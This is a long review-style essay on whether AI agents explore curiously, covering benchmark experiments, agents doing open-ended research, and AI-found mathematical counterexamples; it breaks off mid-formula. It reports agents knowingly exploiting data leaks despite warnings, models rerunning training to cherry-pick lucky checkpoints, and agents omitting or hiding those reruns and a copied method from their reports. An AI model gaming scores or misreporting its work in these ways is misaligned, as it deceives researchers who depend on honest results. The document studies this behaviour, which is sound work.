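Their file-name experiment seems to me the better evidence, though they ran it for a different purpose. On Terminal-Bench, they renamed solution.sh to README.md, a file that agents routinely open and whose name suggests nothing improper. If agents had been ignoring solution.sh to avoid cheating, they should have opened README.md much more often. They interacted with README.md in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for solution.sh.

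Other experiments are also evidence against a general aversion to shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a flaw in the data that they could exploit to raise their public score but not their score on hidden data. For example, the same customers might appear in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. Agents exploited the flaw in 60.2% of runs, and in 54.0% when the instructions warned against it. Six of the seven showed in their reasoning that they knew about the flaw in at least 88% of the runs where they exploited it.

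The two studies used different models and different kinds of shortcut. Prasad and colleagues' agents had to study the data closely and raise a score, so their assigned work led them directly to the shortcut, whereas a planted solution is separate from the work an agent is doing. The two results fit together if agents readily use whatever bears on their current step and pass over the rest, whether or not it looks honest.

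### Silence in the reasoning

The judge could only read what the agents wrote, and more recent models use things they don't mention. In *Beyond the Task*, Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four agents control a simulated household robot through 24 requests, such as finding the owner's keys. The researchers arranged patterns around the house that no request mentioned. An arrow on the floor might point to the room with the item the agent needed to find, or a puddle might spread towards a power strip.

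OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often with the shortcut on than with it off, but it stated the pattern in only 7% of episodes. Rahman and colleagues admit that some of this increase may come from simply following arrows. Still, when a model doesn't mention something, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model failed to notice it.

If the coding agents had been using the planted solutions without saying so, they would have solved more tasks, but their results on SWE-Bench and AppWorld hardly changed. They may still have silently rejected the solutions, which neither the judge nor the success rate could detect.

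The robots' handling of hazards looks more like a failure to connect observations. In 60 episodes under standard instructions, the agents warned the owner only once. Shown the same images in order without a task, every model said that the danger was growing. Adding one sentence that asked the robot to mention any pattern or anything unusual raised the share of episodes in which GPT-6.1 Sol stated the shortcut from 7% to 53%. But the same sentence made all four agents report more patterns that did not exist, and the share of episodes in which Claude Opus 5.5 did so rose from 33% to 79%. Recognising lucky finds requires both a low threshold for noticing and a way of discarding false alarms, and the added sentence only lowered the threshold.

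Lower reasoning effort made no difference for the two models Rahman and colleagues tested this way, although it did on Terminal-Bench. The April experiment used older and mostly smaller models than these, so its exact rates may no longer apply, but agents evidently still attend to the task and little else.

Agents also fail to act on evidence that they are going wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found 68 in which the record contained evidence contradicting the agent's mistake before the failure showed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. Because the study selected runs that failed, it can't show how often agents heed such evidence and recover.

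None of these studies tested people on the same tasks. People also pass over things, as most players did with the ambiguous shapes in the game with ten squares. A programmer would probably open a file called solution.sh, but how often is unknown.

### Sampling or learning

The team that planted the solutions blames a lack of "environmental curiosity", meaning the recognition and investigation of unexpected but relevant observations. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "curiosity" for something more demanding. They point out that a language model in use is a fixed function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Raising the temperature, generating many answers and keeping the best, or retrieving documents changes the input or how words are drawn from the output, but not the function. They call this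 exploring stochastically, and contrast it with updating a model of the thing under study.

Their standard comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have tried for decades to build curiosity into machines. An early idea was to reward an agent for surprise, measured by the error in its predictions. This fails when something is random. Suppose an agent's error in predicting static on a television stays at 10 however long it watches, while its error in predicting a new machine falls from 10 to 6 to 3. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching the television. Later researchers rewarded *learning progress*, the fall in the error, which is zero for the television and 4 and then 3 for the machine. This reward also falls to zero once there is nothing more to learn, so the agent would lose interest in a familiar subject. The simulated players of the shape game did so only after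 their designers had added saturation.

From this tradition Amayuelas and colleagues derive five commitments, four of which also come with a proposed test.

| Commitment | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment will respond to its actions | Compare predictions made before an action with the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions because of what it observes now | See whether errors fall more than in an agent without the observations |
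| Act to learn | Choose actions because it expects to learn from them | Offer two actions of similar use, and see whether it prefers the informative one until researchers remove the curiosity signal |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the original text leaves its context | Clear the context but keep the agent's stored records, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | – |

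Their example is an agent studying a new material. The agent is sampling if it produces varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. It is curious if it keeps competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts, runs the experiment that best separates them and then revises them. Only open-ended work also requires the agent to choose its own questions. By this standard, systems that search for better programs or mathematical constructions within a problem people have defined are not yet open-ended, however much they find.

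Amayuelas and colleagues consider three replies:

- **Learning from context.** A model's predictions do improve as results accumulate in its context, and they accept that this might satisfy the commitments to predict and to update. They answer that the model still doesn't choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement vanishes with the text.
- **Using tools.** Agents that run commands and read the results are already interacting with an environment. They answer that interaction is necessary but not enough, and cite the planted solutions as evidence.
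- **Reinforcement learning.** Training does change a model's weights. They answer that it usually happens before the agent meets the situation in which it has to be curious.

The reply about context is the strongest, and their answer to it depends partly on whether a model with a long record of experiments picks the next one for what it would reveal. They have not settled this, though their own test could measure it. They say themselves that when the relevant computation might be hidden inside a network, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. Their main claim, that current agents do not explore curiously, is stronger than that rule allows.

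They also cite the planted solutions in support of a point that the experiment does not fully support. An agent that opened every solution.sh just to finish sooner would score perfectly on interaction but would not meet the commitment to act to learn. A model's habits can also change while its weights stay fixed, since a question at the right moment raised the rate of interaction from 37% to 53%.

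Some existing systems come close to the standard. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises them from results, without changing the language model's weights. It did best when it sought out prediction errors. A version that followed learning progress did worse because learning progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery compares a model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search when that belief changes a lot. It chooses its own questions, but people supply the datasets. These systems suggest that the disagreement is more about what someone has to build around language models than about what the models can do.

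### Exploring without a task

If a task narrows an agent's attention, one might take the task away and see what the agent looks at. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents into three text-based worlds (a household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game) and told them to find out as much as they could in at most 100 steps. They measured *exploration checkpoint coverage*:

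ECC = (number of checkpoints the agent covered) / (total number of checkpoints)

A checkpoint is a place, an object or a possible action, such as opening a particular drawer. A program extracts the list of checkpoints from the game's internal state and marks each one as covered when the matching text appears in the agent's record. If a room has 20 checkpoints and the agent covers 9, the agent's ECC is 45%.

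Averaged over the three worlds, Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% and GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%. Three small open models covered between 22% and 31%. Some of these stopped early, but others used up their steps and still covered little. In the science world, Llama 3.1 8B took 97.5 steps on average and covered 33.7%, while Claude took 97.8 and covered 89.3%.

Training on tasks alone made the small models worse at exploring. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. In one household, a model trained this way looked at the room, typed "done", and wrote a summary saying that it needed to explore. A model also rewarded for coverage spent 49 steps in the same room. It learned that it could carry only one object at a time and had to open a drawer to see inside, and it covered 87% of the checkpoints.

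Ye and colleagues then gave each explorer's notes to the same small model and had it attempt tasks in those worlds. Claude's notes raised the success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while the small model's own notes lowered it by 2.2, so poor exploration can be worse than none. Mixing one part exploration practice with five parts task practice raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 73.9% to 77.2% without any separate exploring phase, so the two kinds of practice are compatible.

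Ye and colleagues still instructed the agents to be curious and to explore systematically. An agent also gets coverage credit for each thing only once, so it could reach 100% coverage without recognising that anything it found was worth a second look, and it would gain nothing by developing what it found.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent set its own tasks. They gave Qwen3-4B a folder of files, including its own source code, and a place to keep notes between runs. It looked through the files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for finding perfect squares, all common exercises in its training text.

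The agent proposed some tasks again because it had not recorded that it had finished them. Notes that listed each task with its outcome gave the most varied results. Occasional comments from a person also steered it towards newer ideas, but it didn't write those down either, and the effect soon wore off. Nachkov and colleagues report observations without scores, and the model they used was small even for 2025. Ye and colleagues' results for Claude suggest that a stronger model would at least have read more of the files.

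## AI agents given open research questions

A research project rarely comes with a solution file or a list of checkpoints. The researcher has to choose hypotheses, decide how much evidence would settle each one, and judge when to give up on an approach. In 2026 several teams gave AI agents whole projects and budgets of thousands of dollars. An agent that works for days leaves a dated record of its steps, so these experiments can show when it settled on an idea and how it handled unexpected results.

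### Letting a paper's own authors grade the agent

Most evaluations of AI research ability use *verifiable tasks*, whose results a fixed, reliable test can check, such as training a small model to a given standard in less time. Agents do well on many of these, but such tests can't measure how well someone has answered an open question. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider this a weak measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

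Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of a finished paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a NeurIPS submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers. One is about whether a language model's personality traits, such as formality or caution, correspond to directions in which researchers can shift its weights, which would let them measure and combine the traits. The other is about building an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data, such as hospital records, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work without the correct answers for the new data, and it must not go off for harmless changes.

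Each question went to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer and delegate work to helper agents. Each agent had $3,000 of model credits, rented graphics processors for experiments, access to the web, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. Beforehand, twelve of their collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and the median estimate was 30%. The authors rejected both papers.

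| Authors' grade | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The graders did praise the agents for reviewing the literature well, using hundreds of hours of processor time without trouble, and starting from hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but the agents fixed every technical problem except one bug in OpenClaw. The agents' work went wrong between the opening hypotheses and the finished paper.

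### Forty-two hours of exploration, cut to five

In pilot runs, the agents committed to an approach too early. So Kirgis and colleagues told them how long to explore, and barred them from writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough.

The agent working on personality traits set aside 42 hours and planned to evaluate three methods, but its exploration lasted five hours. It quickly tested one method, saw some basic positive results, and dropped the other two without trying them.

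The agent had planned to report that a trained trait would carry over to behaviour it had not trained. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used its computing time to show that the negative result also held in other models. The first internal review scored the paper 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments, which the agent ran. One of them compared its method with a rival that changes a model's internal activity instead of its weights. With equal training budgets, the agent's method was no better, which overturned the paper's main claim.

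The agent then reported that it had finished, although it graded its own paper below a weak acceptance. Given another 24 hours, it spent nine hours of computing on a new method, which failed, and then it stopped. It had used just over a third of its model credits.

The agent working on the alarm tried more ideas but discarded them just as fast. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no alarm of this kind could work, and never changed that decision.

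Both agents rejected ideas based on small tests, mostly with artificial or hand-picked data. They also started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down. Suppose an agent tests three true hypotheses in this order and keeps the first one that passes. If each test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent keeps its most ambitious hypothesis only 30% of the time and rejects all three 34% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it keeps the most ambitious one 80% of the time and rejects all three less than 1% of the time. An agent that uses weak tests therefore loses its best ideas first, and it may treat this as rigour because it is discarding claims that its data don't support.

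Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on the alarm, said that drawing a general conclusion from a few failures was a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but their failure is weak evidence about the signals it hadn't tried.

### Criticism answered with caveats

The agents could get reviews at any time. A helper agent that saw only the finished paper acted as a referee, and Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to use three outside AI reviewing tools. The referee never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision.

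The referee often made the right criticisms. David Africa, who graded the paper on personality, complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits. The referee had already said that they were hand-picked and that they were the most favourable possible case for the method. Nguyen's complaint about generalising from a few failures also appears in the final review of the other paper. But the referee listed these criticisms alongside many minor points, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

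The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". He said the finished paper was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. The most lenient of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

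Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use the models' judgements to train better AI researchers. But they also note that this is uncertain because both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. The AI referee was also too lenient, mostly giving weak rejections to papers that the experts rejected outright. Running it on the two original papers would be an easy check.

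### A surprising result about style

The agent working on personality did come across a result that interested its grader. Earlier research had found *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent trained models only on the style of such answers, and the bad behaviour did not spread. Africa counted this among the paper's strengths because it went against expectations and, as far as he could tell, had not been published before.

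From the run's timeline, this appears to be the negative result that replaced the agent's original headline. The agent repeated it on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and on Llama 3. It seems to have treated the result as a reliable negative finding and missed why a specialist would find it odd. Its referee called the result "close to definitional", arguing that nobody should expect training on a harmless tone to produce harmful actions.

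Africa and the referee might both be partly right. Africa also wrote that the agent had failed to produce harmful behaviour, and he suspected that its small, hand-written training sets were the cause. Emergent misalignment is hard to produce even on purpose. If the training was too weak to cause it with any content, the result is not evidence about style, and the agent would get the same result on every model it tried.

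A better follow-up would have trained one model on harmful answers until the bad behaviour spread, then trained another on the same amount of text in the same style with the harmful content removed. If only the first model misbehaved, the agent would have learned that the content matters, which might have been the start of a much better paper. Instead, the agent extended its finding in the easiest way, by adding models, and did not investigate the question that made the finding interesting. The difference between the two follow-ups resembles that between Fleming's tests of penicillin and a bacteriologist's note that another mould had spoiled a plate.

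### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether Claude or OpenClaw had caused the problem, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question, with the same budget, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own software for coding agents. Whenever the agent stopped with money and time left, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and the program restarted it.

This agent also ran tests that were too small, added nothing substantially new and reported a negative result. It did better than Claude in one respect, by finding and using a real dataset whose distribution had shifted. Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

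It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money was gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing. Claude, by contrast, had narrowed its search within hours and left more than half its credits unspent. Neither agent seems to have based its decision to stop exploring on the strength of its evidence.

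### Creativity, judgement or lock-in

The researchers disagree about the cause. Their paper describes the failure as a lack of judgement and creative problem-solving, but some co-authors see failures of reasoning, and others see *epistemic lock-in*, in which an agent cannot use new information to abandon a position it has taken. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also mention this disagreement in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the same experiment.

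There is some evidence for each view. The agents did not lack creativity at first, since they began with good ideas, but they produced few new ones after those failed. Poor judgement would explain why they trusted such small tests. Lock-in would explain why the alarm agent spent over a hundred hours defending its conclusion, and why neither agent went back to the start. Both could launch helpers that knew nothing of the failed approaches. They routinely launched helpers for other tasks, but rarely to start over.

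A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could stop a run after the first day and give the question to a new agent, with a list of what had failed but none of the earlier agent's arguments. A good new plan would suggest that the original agent was locked in. If the new agent mostly proposed the same approaches, the bottleneck would be ideas. If it proposed good ideas but rejected them on the basis of tiny tests, the bottleneck would be judgement. Lock-in is at least plausible, because models did better in the reward-tree tasks described earlier when they split their queries between independent runs.

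Other features of the experiment make its results less certain. It covers only two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues chose both. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would not put this in a review. That might be fair criticism or the bias that anonymous reviewing is meant to prevent. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days, so the experiment can't show how much better a person would have done.

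The rules may also have pushed the agents towards negative papers by requiring them to submit something and not letting them report that they had no answer. An OpenClaw bug reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the other agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues think this mattered little, since the two runs failed in similar ways. They also disclose that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The full reviews are public, though, and specific enough to be convincing about these two papers.

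Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models could not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with a notepad. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve substantially over ten attempts at the same game. That removes one reason to think that agents can't learn from their own failures, although a game, unlike a research question, has a clear result after each attempt.

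### Reinventing a training method

Expert opinion matters less when results can be measured against a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method for training language models in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their gains with SDPO's.

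Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the gain from the method itself was 15% of SDPO's. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about a point and a half above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

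Claude Opus 4.8 had done the opposite in the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no deliberate misrepresentation and saw the agents drop their most marketable claims. The models differ, but so do the incentives. An agent trying to raise a score can benefit from luck, while an agent facing a sceptical referee can protect itself by claiming less. In both cases the agents put their effort into making a weak result more presentable.

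Before Epoch AI finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. This is the clearest case of early rejection in any of these studies, because the method's human inventors had already shown that it works. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but the model still fell short of the published result.

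Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. This can be true even though the agents did all the engineering in the shadow evaluations, because getting code to run is easier than getting a delicate method to work. When a new method fails, the researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the attempt was faulty, and an agent that usually blames the idea will discard good ones.

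SDPO is a single method that Epoch AI picked because it had succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too and go unpublished, so a person with 3,000 processor hours might often have scored near zero as well. The test shows that these models did not match a good published result, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher on a typical attempt.

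In August 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents without internet access on a training task with a measurable goal, and none of them found a fundamentally new method. The winning runs combined ingredients that resembled published ones. The company found large differences between models in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, which suggests that research judgement varies by model and may improve. *InnovatorBench* (2026), which tested models from 2025, had already reported that agents were impatient and managed resources poorly in long research tasks.

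Newer models may do better at whole projects, but there is little direct evidence yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

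### A research loop with one person's taste

If agents can run experiments but choose them badly, someone could choose the experiments for them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, using a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. Their earlier system worked like the climber in the example of ten places in a row. An agent proposed a change, tested it, and kept it only if the score rose. It drifted into refining whatever was already best.

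The new system runs eleven lines of research side by side and adds two safeguards. Before each experiment, an agent fills in a card with its prediction and the result that would refute it, and can't change either once the experiment begins. Afterwards, other agents have to explain the outcome and name the next open question.

The system also includes *kkanbu*, which stores one researcher's taste as a network of their values, opinions and habits of reasoning. A program searches the network for entries relevant to a question. Kkanbu advises on what to read, what to try next, what to examine in the results and which open question to pursue. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system once with kkanbu and once without it, leaving the agents to make those decisions themselves in the run without it.

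They trained the robot's controllers in rooms with 0.04 obstacles per square metre and tested them in rooms with 0.01 to 0.16. The score gives more weight to crowded rooms:

score = (S₀.₀₁ + S₀.₀₂ + S₀.₀₄ + 1.5 × S₀.₀₈ + 2 × S₀.₁₂ + 2.5 × S₀.₁₆) / 9

Each S is the percentage of attempts in which the robot reached its goal at that density. A controller that always succeeds in the three emptiest rooms and succeeds 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the others scores about 85.6.

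| | With the stored taste | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted, out of completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained controller | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best result without further training | 92.43 | – |
| Experiments that adapted a finished controller | 5 | 0 |

In both runs, the agents refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses and recorded them as refuted. In the run without kkanbu, one agent counted an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure because the threshold on its card was 3.

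The best trained controller came out of two such failures. The controllers learned by imitating an expert program that could see the whole room. An agent first added a training rule that made its controller more consistent, but found that the rule did this by making the robot less responsive to obstacles. It then tried a larger controller with stronger incentives, which also failed. The agent looked for a common cause and found that the expert never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments, so no controller could learn to sidestep by copying it. The agent added sidestepping and braking to the expert, trained the same kind of controller again, and reached 90.96.

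The agents in the shadow evaluations never changed direction in this way. They explained away their failures one by one, whereas this agent used two failures to locate a problem that neither experiment was designed to test. The cards may have made the difference, since they required an explanation each time. But the robot project also had a reliable score and quick simulations, which make it much easier to tell whether a new direction is working. In that respect it is closer to mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a result, than to the two NeurIPS questions.

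Zhang and colleagues credit the cards and the fixed division of work with preventing drift. Their experiment doesn't test that directly, because both runs had the cards and the researchers compared those runs with the earlier system only informally. A third run without the cards would test the cards' effect.

### What the taste changed

With kkanbu, the agents explored all four areas that the stored account lists as its owner's interests. Without it, they kept trying to train a better controller and never considered adjusting one after training. One adjustment that kkanbu proposed was a filter that slows the robot or turns it away when its current movement would lead to a collision. The filter raised an existing controller's score from 87.54 to 92.43. Zhang and colleagues picked the best of five settings using the same rooms that produced the score, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

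The account also helped agents apply lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, agents in seven of the eleven lines separately worked out that the expert program was at fault before any of them acted on it. They also tried the same braking reward in four experiments across three lines. With kkanbu, a failure in one line affected the plans of another within a day. Any shared memory might provide some of this advantage, regardless of the taste it reflects.

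Kkanbu did not make the agents better at choosing lines of research that would succeed. By the researchers' criterion, five of the eleven lines with Kkanbu beat their starting points or reference controllers, compared with four without it. Under a stricter statistical test, the counts were two with it and three without it. Its numerical predictions were routinely wrong, and the larger risks it took led to the project's most expensive failures. However, Kkanbu questioned its successes as sceptically as its failures, and it proposed a test that exposed a weakness in one of its own favoured designs.

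Taste could therefore mean two things that people tend to treat as one. The first is the ability to judge which finds will turn out well, which Africa and Nguyen used when they graded the agents. The second is a settled set of interests that leads someone to look where others don't, like BurnedDirt's fondness for straight lines on Picbreeder. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a written description of a person's preferences can supply the interests without the judgment. Assigned personalities did much the same for the Picbreeder agents.

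Even the gain in variety may have a simpler explanation. The account named adjustment after training as an area of interest, which gave the agents using it an instruction that the others lacked. Adding one sentence to the shared instructions might have had the same effect with much less work than storing someone's taste. The agents without kkanbu also already had much of that taste, because the same researchers had designed the cards and chosen a score that rewards success in crowded rooms. The comparison could therefore miss a real benefit.

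The two runs also had different operators, each using a separate queue of computing jobs, so Zhang and colleagues can't separate kkanbu's effect from the operator's. They expect another researcher's account to lead to different experiments. Running the same system with several researchers' accounts, all under the same operator, would show whether some people's taste leads to better finds or only different ones.

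## AI discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for large leaps by AI systems because judging whether a leap has succeeded doesn't depend on taste. Anyone with enough training can check a mathematical argument line by line, and so can a computer if the argument is written in a suitable language. In 2026, AI models disproved two famous conjectures, one from 1946 and one from 1939.

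### Counting points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give 8 such pairs. A 3 × 3 grid with the same spacing gives 12, six across and six down.

Larger grids do better if the points move closer together. With a spacing of 1/5, a point three steps across and four steps up from another is √(3² + 4²)/5 = 1 unit away, so diagonal pairs count as well. These are the results for 256 points in a 16 × 16 grid:

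| Spacing | Steps that cover one unit | Neighbours one unit away, far from the edge | Pairs in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 5 and 0, 3 and 4 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 1 and 8, 4 and 7 | 16 | 912 |

The last two counts come from Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The finest spacing gives fewer pairs than 1/5 here because many of the neighbours would fall outside the grid, but it gives more from 19 × 19 upwards. As grids grow, ever finer spacings give the most pairs, and the number of pairs per point keeps rising, though extremely slowly.

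Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed δ above 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10^21 points, but the number of pairs eventually exceeds what a square grid gives. The true maximum is still unknown, but it can't exceed roughly n^(4/3), a limit that dates from 1984.

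### Keeping the primes and changing the numbers

Each grid point can be written as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has size 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. Such differences come from prime numbers that split into two factors in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. Erdős's grids keep this number system and use more primes to get more unit differences.

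The model's construction keeps a fixed set of primes and uses number systems of higher and higher *degree* (roughly, the number of dimensions needed to lay the numbers out as a grid). As the degree rises, each of the chosen primes splits into more factors. The points form a grid in many dimensions, and the construction projects it onto the plane while preserving the unit distances.

If each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of pairs by 110, then f increases give n = 100^f points and 110^f pairs. The number of pairs is therefore about n^1.02, however large f becomes. The proof's bounds have this form. Larger number systems also introduce losses that could cancel the gain, but number theorists already knew of infinite chains of systems in which those losses grow slowly enough.

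In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians check and simplify the proof and trace most of its ingredients to earlier work. They identify the growing degree as a new ingredient. Sawin, one of the nine, explains that it was hard to find because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace its number system with a single larger one, and every such system gives exactly Erdős's bound. Someone who tried one system after another would see no improvement and no reason to continue. The search for the skull on Picbreeder had a similar obstacle, because the pictures that led to it didn't look like skulls.

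Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using systems whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress.

### How OpenAI's model reached the proof

People chose the question. Erdős posed it, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, listed it among his top ten in April 2026. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of these problems. The company describes the model as general-purpose and says it was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result.

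Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the proof "in one shot", and that people then improved the writing with the help of OpenAI's Codex. One shot may not mean one attempt, because OpenAI has not published how many times it ran the model on this problem before the first success. Nor has it published how the model did on the rest of the collection. OpenAI later measured the success rate on this problem, and Understanding AI reports that the model solved it about half the time with the largest budget. At that rate, three runs would produce at least one proof about seven times in eight, so the result was not a rare accident.

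The success rate doesn't show how the other half of the runs failed. A model that reports that it found no proof is much more useful than one that presents a false proof as confidently as a correct one. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, points out that the announcement leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes hundreds of pages of output, of which outside experts saw only an edited version. In one published passage, the model writes that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients), though perhaps of enormous degree. It then suggests that this degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This is the closest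 example in the record of the model following up an unexpected intermediate result.

Arul Shankar, who read the edited reasoning, says that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, tried many ideas quickly, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. The model recognised a good idea and then refined it, whereas the Picbreeder agents had trouble moving from one idea to the next. But the model was looking for a counterexample all along, so its discovery was less accidental than Fleming's. We also can't tell from the edited reasoning how many good leads the model dropped.

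OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to examine the number theory, and he wrote that he was soon convinced. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That version and a separate Lean version of about 33,000 lines both assume the same two older theorems.

### Three points with the same image

The second conjecture is about maps that take in several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each calculated by adding and multiplying. The map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches space around a point. If it isn't zero, different inputs near that point give different outputs, so the map can be reversed there. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed everywhere by a single map of the same kind. For maps with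 one input and one output, the answer is yes, because only a straight line has a constant slope.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample for three numbers that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Writing p for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

- p³z + y²p(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xp²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
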